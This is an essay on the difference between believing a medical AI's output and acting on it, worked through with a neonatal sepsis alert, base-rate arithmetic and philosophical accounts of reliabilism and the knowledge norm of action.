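# Believing an AI's output and acting on it: doxastic and pragmatic trust

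## Two things that trusting an AI's output can mean

A person has *doxastic trust* in a source, such as an AI system, when they come to believe a claim because the source makes it, and *pragmatic trust* when they use the claim as a sufficient reason for a decision. People seldom need to distinguish the two in everyday life. The difference matters when someone has to decide before the facts are known and a mistake in either direction does harm, which is why much of the discussion concerns medicine.

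A program that tracks a preterm baby's heart rate and blood oxygen might alert a doctor in a neonatal intensive care unit to possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The standard test, a blood culture, is slow. Kumar, Phillips and colleagues (2026) report in *A machine learning system enables just-in-time risk-stratified sepsis evaluations* that their hospital in St. Louis incubates cultures for four days. *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal Sepsis Prediction*, a 2026 review, describes this period of uncertainty as the gap in which AI might help. An infected baby can die during the wait. But exposure to antibiotics in infancy disrupts the gut bacteria and raises the risk of immune and metabolic disease later in life, and overuse breeds resistance.

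The doctor has to decide quickly whether the alert is true and what she should do. Answering either question doesn't settle the other.

### Where the definitions come from

The terms "doxastic trust" and "pragmatic trust" come from Marianna Ganapini's *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), a short piece for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that summarises a journal article of the same name. Ganapini says a person trusts a source on some issue if she is willing to believe what it says about the issue (doxastic trust), to use what it says as a sufficient reason for a specific decision, such as "making a certain diagnosis" (pragmatic trust), or both. She adds that the two kinds of trust might have different standards.

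In the article behind the summary, Durán and Jongsma (2021) draw the contrast in other words. They discuss black box algorithms, which are programs whose inner steps no human can follow. They think a physician can be justified in believing such a program's results, provided the program is reliable, a view they call computational reliabilism. But they hold that justified belief is necessary but not sufficient for being justified in acting on the results.

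In their best example, an algorithm detects a raised risk of late-onset sepsis in a preterm baby. Some physicians put safety first by giving antibiotics at once. Others, also putting safety first, wait for symptoms because they think the side effects are proportionate only once it is certain that the baby is developing the infection. The first group will treat some babies who would have stayed well, and the second will treat some sick babies too late. The two groups can hold exactly the same belief about the baby's risk and still disagree about what to do.

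Ganapini describes two things a person may do with an output, well or badly: believe it and act on it, whereas Durán and Jongsma ask when she is entitled to do them. In Ganapini's terms, they argue that a doctor may be right to trust an algorithm doxastically but wrong to trust it pragmatically, and that she is never right to trust it pragmatically without good grounds for believing its output.

### Two loose ends

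Ganapini's definitions are serviceable, but they leave a couple of things open.

Within a page, Ganapini moves from claiming that an algorithm's output should rarely be a sufficient reason for a decision to the different claim that it should rarely be the *only* reason. Suppose the baby has also stopped breathing twice in the past hour. If the doctor thinks either the alert or the breathing would have been enough to justify antibiotics, the alert is a sufficient reason but not her only one. A tired colleague who gives antibiotics because of the alert and looks at nothing else has only one reason, whether or not it is sufficient. No alert is sufficient entirely by itself, since it supports giving antibiotics only if the doctor already assumes that they work on this kind of infection and that the baby isn't already on them. Probably the most workable reading is that the doctor uses the alert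 as a sufficient reason if, given what she already knows and wants, she would act on it without looking for more evidence of infection.

The example of "making a diagnosis" combines a belief and an act. The doctor believes that the baby has sepsis. She also enters the diagnosis in the record, which starts a course of treatment and changes how the next shift handles the baby. Durán and Jongsma call diagnostic and treatment decisions "fundamentally evaluative judgements", in which doctors weigh risks as well as read evidence. The belief and the act can be hard to separate, as in the St. Louis study. Kumar and colleagues counted a baby as having sepsis if the blood culture was positive and the baby had at least five days of antibiotics, or if the culture was negative but doctors treated the baby for a sepsis-like illness for at least five days. Seven of their 21 cases were culture-negative.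 In those seven, the decision to keep treating was part of why the baby counted as a sepsis case. It is clearer to ask separately what the doctor believes about the baby and what she writes, orders or gives.

### Belief, credence and reliance

Belief in the ordinary sense is all or nothing, while *credence* is degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose an alert raises a doctor's credence that a baby has an infection from 0.05 to 0.2. She still does not believe that the baby is infected. Ganapini's definition covers only coming to believe, so strictly she has no doxastic trust in the alert, even though she quadrupled her estimate because of it. She may fully believe a weaker claim, that the baby's risk has gone up. Much of the confusion about whether doctors "believe" an algorithm comes from not saying which claim is meant.

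*Reliance* is different again. In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (*Minds and Machines*, 2025), Ferrario adopts the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's definition, on which relying on something to do a thing means acting on the supposition that it will. People rely on colleagues, microwave doors and tides. The supposition need not be a belief, and on Goldberg's view a person can rely on something without being aware of it. A nurse who always goes first to the babies with alerts is relying on the other monitors to be right when they are silent. Her way of working turns out well only if they are, but she may never have formed an opinion about whether they are.

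The reasons for relying on something also differ from the reasons for believing it. The doctor may rely on a monitor because it is the only one working. That is a good reason to rely on it, but it isn't evidence that the monitor is accurate.

Pragmatic trust usually comes with reliance, but not always. A doctor who knows that most alerts are false but still gives antibiotics as a precaution treats the alert as a sufficient reason to act. She is hardly relying on this particular alert being correct, just as someone who takes an umbrella because of a doubtful forecast isn't counting on rain. If she relies on anything, it is on alerts being right often enough.

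### Four combinations

Since a person can believe an output or not, and can act on it or not, there are four positions to be in.

| | Acts on the output | Does not act on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Believes it** | A doctor concludes from the alert that the baby is infected and starts antibiotics. | A surgeon believes the scan software that finds gallstones, and leaves them alone because they cause no pain. |
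| **Does not believe it** | A doctor thinks the baby is probably well, and starts antibiotics because of the alert and the danger of waiting. | A doctor sees that a sensor has slipped, dismisses the alert and gives nothing. |

Ganapini requires only that a person believe the output, act on it, or both, so three of these four people can count as trusting the machine. If we hear that a doctor "trusts the alert", we therefore don't know whether she believes it, acts on it, or does both.

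Neonatal staff act without belief every day when they treat babies for sepsis on clinical suspicion alone. At the St. Louis hospital, every baby evaluated for sepsis gets antibiotics once staff have taken the cultures. Kumar and colleagues found no sepsis in 170 of 191 such evaluations, although in 50 of those the baby had an infection somewhere else, such as the urinary tract. Nobody who knew those figures would believe that a given baby under evaluation had sepsis, but it is hard to call the treatment unreasonable.

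This casts some doubt on the "necessary" half of Durán and Jongsma's thesis. If a justified belief *that the baby is infected* were necessary for giving antibiotics, the hospital's routine would be unjustified. The thesis is more plausible if the required belief is about the odds of infection or the likely benefit of treatment. Durán and Jongsma do say at one point that a physician needs reliable knowledge that the treatment is likely to benefit the patient, but even that is too strong if "likely" means more likely than not.

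Psychologists draw a related distinction that is easy to confuse with this one. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, separate the attitude of trust from trusting behaviour and report that the two can diverge in either direction. Some people say they trust a system but don't use it. In one cross-cultural study, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements about as much on advice from either. Everett and colleagues class changing one's judgement as behaviour, but on Ganapini's definitions a person who changes her mind on a machine's advice has trusted it doxastically. Evidence of a gap between attitude and behaviour is therefore not necessarily evidence of a gap between belief and action.

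### Whether anyone can trust a machine at all

Many philosophers would object to the word "trust" in all of the above. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of them regard trust as reliance plus something more. A common way to identify the extra element is to look at what happens when things go wrong. The same encyclopedia describes Annette Baier's view that people who trust someone can be betrayed, whereas those who merely rely on someone can only be disappointed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives Katherine Hawley's example of a shelf that collapses under a vase. The owner may be annoyed, but it would be inappropriate to feel betrayed.

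Ryan (2020) argues in *In AI We Trust* that an AI system doesn't meet the conditions of theories that tie trust to goodwill or obligation, because it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. It does meet the conditions of theories that treat trust as a rational estimate of performance, but Ryan replies that these theories describe reliance rather than trust. On this view, calling AI trustworthy also shifts responsibility away from the people who make and use it.

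Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, imagine a health insurer that uses a certified program to score people's risk of illness and uses the scores to set premiums. A customer might accept that the program is well made and still distrust it because the insurer profits from high scores. That distrust concerns the people behind the program and what they want, and a definition of trust in terms of belief and sufficient reasons covers it only indirectly.

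Others have looked for a sense in which trust in machines is more than a mistake. Philip Nickel proposes that a clinician trusts an AI system when she gives it discretionary authority, that is, when she lets it answer some medical question within set limits. The people who built and deployed the system are responsible for making sure it deserves this authority. Starke and Ienca, in *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, adopt much the same account and add that a user who checks every recommendation against current guidelines is not trusting the system in this sense, because she has not left the question to it. The questions a clinician leaves to the system may be factual (is this baby infected?) or practical (which treatment?), so discretionary authority covers both of Ganapini's kinds of trust without separating them.

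Ferrario instead treats trust as a property that reliance has to some degree. In Ferrario's example, Bob, a lung specialist, uses an AI system to read X-rays. He follows the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong, exactly as often as his colleagues do, but to do so he rereads the documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface. His colleagues get the same results with far less checking. They rely on the system with more trust than Bob does because, for Ferrario, trust rises as monitoring falls and as confidence in the system grows. On this account, all reliance involves some trust, so the question of whether machines are the right kind of thing to trust no longer arises. Critics will say that Ferrario has dodged this question, but the account does give researchers something they can measure.

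Whether only people can be trusted makes little difference to the doctor with the alert. Anyone who thinks so can read "doxastic trust" as believing the output and "pragmatic trust" as taking it as reason enough to act. The doctor still has to decide whether to believe the alert and whether it is reason enough to act.

### The infection alert in numbers

To make those questions easier to work through, suppose that 1,000 preterm babies pass through a unit, 50 of them are infected, and the program raises an alert for 200.

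| | Infected | Not infected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| **No alert** | 10 | 790 | 800 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

There are 40 correct alerts, 160 false alerts, 10 missed infections and 790 correct silences. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) explains the standard measures calculated from such a table. *Sensitivity* is the share of infected babies for whom the program raises an alert (40 out of 50, or 80%). *Specificity* is the share of uninfected babies for whom it stays silent (790 out of 950, or about 83%). *Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that are correct (40 out of 200, or 20%).

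When an alert sounds, the doctor needs the last figure, the chance that a baby with an alert is infected. Sensitivity is the share of infected babies that the program flags, but she doesn't know whether this baby is infected. If she reads "80% sensitive" as "80% likely to be infected", she overstates the danger fourfold. Before the alert, knowing only that the baby was in the unit, she should have put the chance of infection at 5%. After the alert, she should put it at 20%. If the monitor had stayed silent, she should have put it at 10 in 800, a little over 1%.

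Positive predictive value depends on how common the infection is as well as on the program. With sensitivity and specificity written as proportions, and prevalence as the share of babies who are infected, the formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

For the invented alert, that gives 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.16), or 0.2. The real score from St. Louis shows how much prevalence matters. At the cut-off that Kumar and colleagues preferred, its sensitivity was 71% and its specificity 81%, both slightly worse than the invented alert's. Yet 32% of its high scores were correct (15 out of 47), because the team scored only babies whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis, and 11% of those evaluations ended in a sepsis diagnosis. In a unit where 5% of babies were infected, about 17% of high scores would be correct at the same sensitivity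 and specificity. These figures may slightly overstate the score's accuracy, since the team chose the cut-off using the same 191 evaluations.

So a doctor who knows her numbers will not believe, on the alert alone, that the baby is infected. Four times in five it isn't. That leaves her in the bottom row of the table of combinations, choosing between acting without belief and doing neither, and to choose well she has to answer several questions, roughly in this order:

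1. How far should she believe the alert, and what would she need to know about the program to be justified in that?
2. If she is justified in believing it, is that enough to act on?
3. How probable does infection have to be before treating is better than not treating (the treatment threshold)?
4. Is infection what her decision turns on, or does she need to know something else, such as whether this baby would benefit from the drug?
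5. If she doesn't believe the alert, may she still take it as a premise in deciding what to do, which philosophers call acceptance?
6. What should she do if her own examination of the baby points the other way?
7. What does she owe the baby and the parents, whichever way she decides?

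## Deciding whether to believe the output

Suppose the infection alert comes from a black box, so nobody can check how the program arrived at it. Computational reliabilism is an attempt to show that the doctor can still have grounds for believing the alert, based on evidence that people can gather without seeing inside the program.

### Belief from a reliable process

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, worked out the view for computer simulations, which run through far more steps than anyone could check. They began with process reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Goldman compares such a process to an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more probable that the next cup will be good, whereas a good cup from a bad machine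 was just luck. In computational reliabilism the machine is a program:

*A person S is justified in believing p at time t if S believes p as a result of m, where p is a proposition about a program's results and m is a reliable program.*

Durán and Jongsma apply this to an imaginary black box, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses for different cancers. Dose-AI gets doses right most of the time, so the staff are justified in believing that a given dose is right, even though none of them could retrace the calculation.

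On Goldman's theory, the doctor doesn't have to know that the program is reliable to be justified in believing its alert. Two doctors could see the same alert on identical screens, and only one would be justified in believing it, because only her hospital had bought a reliable program. Durán and Formanek object that this doesn't explain why scientists bother to test anything. They add that anyone who calls a method reliable must be able to give reasons, and that the tests used to show a program is reliable must themselves be reliable. They admit that they can't say where this chain of tests ends. For the infection alert, it would probably end at the blood culture, which is also an imperfect test.

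So the doctor does not need to understand the program, but someone must have good evidence that it works. Durán and Formanek describe four kinds of evidence, which later papers call *reliability indicators*.

### What counts as evidence of reliability

The first indicator is verification and validation. Engineers verify a program by checking that it computes what its designers intended, and validate it by comparing its results with the world. They could verify the infection alert by feeding it artificial recordings for which they know the right output, and validate it by comparing its alerts with blood cultures.

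Robustness analysis means building several models with different structures and checking whether they give the same result. Durán and Formanek's example is a pair of simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and the other of populations linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though 5 to 10% more people fell ill in the second. Such agreement is weaker evidence when the models share inputs, and these two started from the same initial conditions. Two infection alerts trained on data from the same hospital's babies could easily agree because they make the same mistake.

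A third source is the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, since programmers tend to keep techniques that have worked and drop those that haven't. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) gives the Therac-25 as an example of a failure that changed practice. This radiation therapy machine gave patients overdoses, and its makers had not tested its software properly. The final source is expert knowledge. Experts choose the assumptions that go into a program and judge whether its results are plausible.

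Of these indicators, Durán and Formanek usually rank verification and validation above expert knowledge, which they call rather weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic. They make an exception for fields such as climate science, where data to validate against are scarce. Durán and Jongsma are nevertheless most interested in expert knowledge, because they think medicine depends so much on expert judgement. That emphasis seems wrong for the infection alert. Unlike climate scientists, a neonatal unit has a steady supply of cases whose outcomes become known within days, so validation ought to count for most.

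In his newer version, Durán sorts the indicators into three groups: technical performance, the use of accepted scientific concepts and theories, and scrutiny by the wider scientific community. He thinks performance alone is not enough. His main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen criminal a higher score than a randomly chosen non-criminal. Durán misreads this figure as meaning that the network classified about 95% of faces correctly. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had apparently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still denies that anyone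 was justified in believing a person to be a criminal on this basis, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions that the network does not represent.

Durán's verdict doesn't obviously follow from his definition of a reliable program as one that produces true outputs most of the time. If the network correctly identified criminals in new photographs of every sort, its lack of a theory would be puzzling but hardly a reason to disbelieve it. The lack of a theory is better taken as a warning that the network may not stay accurate beyond the original photographs, a doubt Durán also raises. The same applies to the infection alert, which is more likely to work on new babies if it responds to heart rate changes known to accompany sepsis than if it responds to which cot a baby is in.

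### Whether explanations help

A more natural way to deal with a black box is to try to explain its output. Engineers have written tools that do this, for example by producing a heat map of the parts of a scan that mattered most. Durán and Jongsma argue that these tools only move the opacity somewhere else. A doctor who looks at the heat map needs a reason to believe that it shows what the black box did, because the tool may have grouped the data misleadingly or left out variables that mattered. To be justified in believing that the tool makes the black box transparent, she would first need the tool itself to be transparent, which raises the same problem again.

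This is a good argument against anyone who thinks a heat map is reassuring in itself. It is a weaker argument for preferring reliabilism, because it requires something of P that reliabilism doesn't require of A. If testing can justify belief in A's outputs without anyone seeing inside A, then testing can do the same for P. For example, engineers could remove the stretch of the recording that P highlights and see whether the alert goes away. The regress also looks much like the chain of tests for which Durán and Formanek couldn't find an end.

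The argument also does not apply to programs simple enough for people to read directly, such as a short list of decision rules. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, has argued that medicine should use only programs that people can interpret. Durán and Jongsma reply that insisting on this may defeat the purpose of having AI. Whether it would depends on how much accuracy a readable program loses, which has to be judged task by task.

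Durán and Jongsma's view of transparency is unclear. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that the abstract of Durán and Jongsma's paper says computational reliabilism doesn't require transparency, while a later passage calls transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black box is reliable. These two claims contradict each other. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, present their view as an alternative to transparency that doesn't require opening the algorithm, but they don't mention the sentence that calls transparency necessary. The best repair is probably to drop "necessary" and treat a well-tested explanation as one more indicator of reliability, which is how the passage begins. Durán's later definition of justified belief doesn't mention transparency.

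### Right most of the time

A reliable program, then, is one whose outputs are true most of the time. The infection alert meets this standard because it is right about 83% of babies. Out of 1,000, it sounds for 40 who are infected and does not sound for 790 who are uninfected. Taken at face value, computational reliabilism implies that when the alert sounds, the doctor is justified in believing that the baby is infected. But four out of five beliefs she formed this way would be false.

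The trouble is that "most of the time" can refer to several different sets of occasions.

| Rule for forming beliefs | Beliefs formed | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe whatever the program indicates | 1,000 | 830 | 83% |
| Believe "infected" when there is an alert | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Believe "not infected" when there is none | 800 | 790 | 99% |
| Ignore the program and believe "not infected" every time | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

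The 83% is an average of a very good rule and a very bad one, and a doctor who believes an alert about a baby is following the bad one. A reliabilist can accept this by taking the process that produced the doctor's belief to be *believing alerts* rather than *believing the program*, but the definition doesn't require this choice. The formal statement that Durán and Jongsma quote doesn't help either. It says only that a reliable program's next results are more likely to be trustworthy than they would be if the first results had come from an unreliable process by luck, and it sets no minimum for how likely that must be.

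The last row shows a problem with judging reliability only by the share of true outputs. Someone who assumed every baby was well, without looking at the monitor, would be right more often than the program but would miss all 50 infections. Palermos (2023) argues that reliabilist philosophers have neglected two other dimensions of reliability, specificity and recall (also called sensitivity). Assuming every baby is well has a sensitivity of zero, compared with 80% for the program.

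Whether an alert justifies believing that the baby is infected depends on how likely the alert must be to be correct. If it only has to be more likely right than wrong, the program's current sensitivity and specificity would be good enough only in a unit where more than about 17% of babies were infected. If nine alerts in ten have to be correct and the infection rate stays at 5%, the program would have to cut its false alerts from 160 to no more than four. The second standard is closer to what "believe" ordinarily means, because few people would call a belief justified when it has an even chance of being false.

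She can justifiably believe that this baby's risk of infection is about 20%. That belief requires only about one in five babies with alerts to be infected, whereas believing that the baby is infected would require most of them to be. Statisticians call a program *calibrated* if outcomes match its stated probabilities in this way. Calibration alone doesn't make a program useful, since one that put every baby's risk at 5% would also be calibrated if 5% of all babies were infected. The alert is useful because it is calibrated and also separates babies at 20% risk from babies at 1%.

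Whether to believe an output therefore depends largely on what one takes it to be. Grindrod (2019), in *Computational Beliefs*, borrows the term *deliverance* from the philosopher Ernest Sosa. An instrument's deliverance is the proposition that it presents as true, as its designers intended. Grindrod thinks people can be justified in believing the deliverances of learning algorithms, and gives the example of a patient who forms a belief about cancer from a highly accurate diagnostic system. Two manufacturers could sell the same infection-alert program with different words on the screen. A doctor who believed a screen reading "infected" would usually be wrong, but one who believed a screen reading "risk about 1 in 5" would be right.

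The figure of 20% is uncertain. If the 200 alerts are a sample of the alerts the program will raise in future, the usual 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 15% to 26%. For the 47 high scores at the St. Louis hospital, of which 15 were correct, it runs from about 20% to 46%. Riley and colleagues complain that most clinical prediction models give only a single figure for a patient's risk, and argue that they should also give such a range.

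Grote's *Trustworthy medical AI systems need to know when they don't know* (2021), a reply to Durán and Jongsma, also discusses uncertainty. Grote suggests that estimates of a program's uncertainty can serve as a further reliability indicator, though they are not enough by themselves. Durán and Jongsma accept both points in their response. They add that their list of indicators was never meant to be complete, and that different indicators support different degrees of trust. Degrees of trust fit the infection alert better than their original all-or-nothing talk of justified belief, because the alert's record warrants raising a doctor's credence in infection only from 0.05 to 0.2.

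### From past babies to this one

The 20% describes a group of 200 babies. To apply it to one baby, the doctor has to assume that this is the right group for him. Suppose that 50 of the 200 alerts were for babies born before 28 weeks, and that 20 of those 50 were correct. Then 40% of alerts for very early babies are correct, but only about 13% of the rest (20 out of 150). If this baby was born at 26 weeks, he belongs both to a group with a 20% risk and to a group with a 40% risk. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. Reliabilists face a version of it called the generality problem. The process that produces a belief belongs to many kinds at once, some reliable and some not, and reliabilists need a way to choose which kind to judge the belief by.

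The doctor should usually prefer the narrower group if the feature that defines it makes a difference to the risk, so in this case 40% is the better figure. But each extra detail leaves fewer past cases to count, and a group containing only this baby has none. Where to stop narrowing is a matter of judgement, and doctors with the same data may stop in different places.

A program's reliability can vary between hospitals as well as between babies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability (success across all or many of a method's uses) from local reliability (success in situations like the one at hand). The doctor needs local reliability. Durán allows that a program may be only locally reliable, and gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. After some success in the United States, it did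 badly in South Korea and Denmark, where only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best diagnosis. Agreeing with local doctors isn't the same as being right, so the example is less clear than it looks. But it does show that a program's good reputation at one hospital is poor evidence of how well it will work at another.

There is a related disagreement about what reliability is. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes computational reliabilism as a frequentist view, on which a program's reliability is how often it has been right. Durán says he prefers to treat it as a propensity, a tendency to be right over a suitable range of cases, whether or not they come up. On the propensity view, a program's record elsewhere is evidence about how it will do in a new unit, but its reliability there depends partly on the unit's own circumstances. That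 gives the hospital a reason to run the program silently for a while and count how often it is right before any doctor acts on its output.

Developers could make the comparison easier by publishing how they designed the program, a practice known as *design publicity*. They would disclose the program's goals and the values behind them, how they turned these into code, how well the program performs, what errors it makes, and whether retraining has changed its outputs. A doctor could then find out whether the training data included babies as premature as her patient. One advantage over heat maps is that developers can provide this information without seeing inside the black box. It doesn't replace local testing, because developers can only publish what they know.

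Even a program's track record in the doctor's own unit can go out of date. Véliz and colleagues imagine a program that judges how severe a patient's cancer is. Some patients live near a toxic factory, and when their scans are doubtful, the program correctly classes the cancer as serious. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the program still treats their postcode as a bad sign, so some patients have unnecessary operations. Nobody notices, because a patient who recovers after unnecessary surgery looks just like one whom surgery saved. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised trials, not Durán and Jongsma's indicators, can reveal this kind of overtreatment.

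Something similar could happen to the infection alert if better hygiene cut the infection rate from 5% to 2%. With sensitivity and specificity unchanged, the program would now give 16 correct alerts and about 165 false ones for every 1,000 babies, so only 9% of alerts would be correct. Its overall accuracy would still be 83%, so anyone who monitored only that figure would conclude that nothing had changed. The doctor would go on believing that an alert meant a 20% risk of infection, which would be more than twice the actual risk. Staff could discover this without a randomised trial by comparing the alerts with blood cultures. The claim that only trials are sufficient is more convincing when treatment destroys the evidence that it was unnecessary, as with the removed tumours.

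Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, has since proposed a rule for such changes. When the conditions that made a program reliable no longer hold, users should suspend their judgement that it is reliable until the conditions return or somebody adapts the program. His example is face recognition when people began wearing masks during the pandemic. The rule seems right, but it depends on someone noticing the change. A slow fall in the infection rate is harder to notice than masks because only people counting infections can see it.

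### Rare but serious errors

That paper mainly answers an objection from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who thinks reliabilists consider how often a program errs but should also consider how serious its errors are. A program might be right so often that one bad mistake hardly changes its record, yet that mistake might be serious enough that nobody could keep treating the program as a source of knowledge. Durán illustrates this with the first Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software came from the Ariane 4, where it had worked, and failed when the new rocket's horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the software to store.

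Durán says users should trace a serious error to the indicator that failed, and repair or replace it. Sometimes they had no relevant indicator. NarxCare, an American program that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, flagged a woman as a likely misuser because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. No accuracy statistic would have warned her doctors. For this sort of error, Durán says the relevant community has to debate and cross-check a program's critical outputs, which he concedes is a partial return to relying on people.

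Humphreys's objection conflates two ways in which an error can be serious. One of the infection alert's ten silent failures could kill a baby, but that doesn't change the probability that a baby without an alert is infected, which is still a little over 1%. The harm should affect what the doctor does when the monitor is silent. Other errors are serious because of what they reveal about how a system works. Durán cites a well-known program that told huskies from wolves by looking for snow in the background. Labelling one husky photographed in snow as a wolf would barely lower its accuracy, but would be a good reason to doubt the rest of its outputs. Only this second kind of seriousness should change what the doctor believes.

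### What attitude to take to one output

Doctors often have good reasons to be confident in a program, such as a regulator's approval, the hospital's decision to buy it, and results published in a journal. Hanhart and Zohar (2026), in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, argue that these are reasons to trust the people and institutions behind the program, who have made commitments and can be held accountable, but that they don't justify relying on its output for an individual patient. Like Ferrario, they take trust to mean relying on something with less checking. They think a doctor may rely on a single output, but not trust it, and only to the degree that she has validated it for that patient.

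They give three reasons for treating a program differently from a colleague whose reasoning is equally hard to follow. First, a colleague, unlike a program, can answer questions and take the blame. Second, a colleague's mistakes are scattered, whereas a program's affect the same kinds of patient in every hospital that uses it. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals had adopted, missed 67% of septic patients when outside researchers tested it. Third, a program is validated on a population, while the doctor is responsible for a decision about an individual patient.

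The third reason is the hardest to assess. Hanhart and Zohar say that excellent performance across a population entails nothing about whether the program has classified this patient correctly. That is true, but it is also true of blood tests and drug trials, and doctors still draw conclusions about individuals from those. The competent doctor Hanhart and Zohar describe states which population the program was validated on, says whether her patient belongs to it, and names a condition under which she wouldn't rely on the output. She is choosing a reference class carefully, which gives her a better-founded probability, and there doesn't seem to be any further, non-statistical warrant for her to obtain about the individual case. So their argument counts against inferring "this baby is infected" from "this is a well-tested program", but not against believing that the baby's risk is about 20%.

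More troubling, they point out that a program may attach a probability of 0.94 to its output and be badly wrong about patients of a certain kind, or images from a certain camera, because the score reflects the data the program learned from. The score can't show that a case is unlike those the program was tested on. If the infection alert came with a figure of 20%, the doctor would need to know that someone had compared that figure with what happened to babies like the one she is treating.

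How much a doctor can check at the bedside depends partly on what the machine displays. Hanhart and Zohar describe a study in which Sarah Lebovitz and colleagues watched radiologists use AI tools in three departments of a hospital. Only the radiologists reading chest CT scans regularly worked out why the tool's reading differed from their own. They could scroll through neighbouring slices, change the contrast and compare earlier images. Radiologists reading a single X-ray of a hand had almost nothing to check the output against, and they either accepted it or ignored it. A neonatal monitor that displays the heart-rate trace along with the alert at least lets the doctor see whether a sensor has slipped.

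## Deciding whether a justified belief is enough to act on

Suppose a baby's monitor has stayed silent, and the doctor is thinking of moving him to a smaller hospital that is nearer his parents but has no intensive care unit. Of the 800 babies without an alert, 790 were uninfected, so she has good grounds for believing he isn't infected. Durán and Jongsma would say this doesn't settle whether she may act on the belief, because they think justified belief is necessary for that but not sufficient. Some philosophers hold what looks like the opposite view, at least for beliefs that amount to knowledge. They think that if she knows he isn't infected, she may act on it.

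### The knowledge norm of action

In *Knowledge and Action*, Hawthorne and Stanley (2008) defend a *knowledge norm* of action. Under this norm, when a choice depends on a proposition, a person may treat that proposition as a reason for acting only if she knows it (the *necessity claim*), and she may do so whenever she knows it (the *sufficiency claim*).

A choice depends on a proposition if the best option when the proposition is true differs from the best option when it is false. Whether to give antibiotics depends on whether the baby is infected, assuming the drugs would help an infected baby and only harm a healthy one. The surgeon's choice doesn't depend on whether her patient has painless gallstones, because she wouldn't operate either way. Without this restriction, the sufficiency claim would let people treat any irrelevant fact they knew as a reason.

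Standard decision theory includes no such norm. It bases rational action on a person's credences and how much she values the possible outcomes, whether or not she knows anything. Hawthorne and Stanley think this ignores how people actually criticise each other. If a doctor uses a needle that he doesn't know to be safe, he looks negligent, even if he was very confident and the needle turns out to be safe. They also describe someone who holds one of 10,000 tickets in a lottery with a $5,000 prize and reasons that the ticket will lose, so he may as well sell it for a cent. The reasoning is absurd, and they think the best explanation is that he doesn't know the ticket will lose. The ticket is worth 50 cents on average, and selling it for a cent would make sense only if its chance of winning were below 1 in 500,000.

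Those examples support the necessity claim. For the sufficiency claim, Brown (2008), in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, describes a commuter who has to catch the 5.20 train to meet friends at six. Her partner rings at 5.20, finds her still in the office, and complains that she knew when the train left and should have gone. If knowledge is enough to act on, that explains why the complaint is fair.

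But Brown, a critic of the norm, doesn't think such complaints prove much. Someone sharing out a stew might defend giving Alison the biggest portion by saying that she is training for a marathon. This is a good defence, even though training for a marathon is neither necessary for deserving the biggest portion (Sarah might be pregnant) nor sufficient (Sarah might be starving). People also use weaker and stronger words than "know" when they criticise. A man who comes home without potatoes may be told that he *thought* there were none left, and a teenager who leaves a party late may be told that she wasn't *certain* there would be a bus. Brown concludes that the standard for acting on a proposition varies with the situation, and is sometimes lower than knowledge and sometimes higher.

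The sufficiency claim allows the doctor to count "he isn't infected" as a reason to move the baby, but it doesn't imply that this is a *sufficient* reason, which pragmatic trust in Ganapini's sense requires. The baby may also need oxygen that the smaller hospital can't supply. Hawthorne and Stanley could agree with Durán and Jongsma about that case. The two pairs would disagree only about someone who knows the proposition, has settled everything else, and still shouldn't act because her grounds for the proposition aren't strong enough.

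### Acting on what one doesn't know

The necessity claim seems clearly wrong in the case of the infection alert. The doctor doesn't know that a baby with an alert is infected, but giving the baby antibiotics may still be right.

Hawthorne and Stanley answer this with the example of a driver at a fork in the road who thinks the restaurant is probably to the left and has no map or phone. She may not treat "the restaurant is on the left" as her reason for turning left, but she may treat "it is more likely to be on the left" as her reason, provided she knows that. She could also act on the facts that make it likely, for example that three of the five people she asked pointed left. Similarly, the doctor may act on her knowledge that the baby's risk is about one in five, or that 40 of 200 alerts were correct and this baby has an alert.

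The two reasons lead to different behaviour. As Hawthorne and Stanley point out, someone who thinks rain is likely takes an umbrella on her walk, whereas someone who believes it will rain cancels the walk. A doctor who takes the infection as given may start antibiotics and stop looking for other causes of the alert. If she is acting on a one-in-five risk, she will start antibiotics but keep looking.

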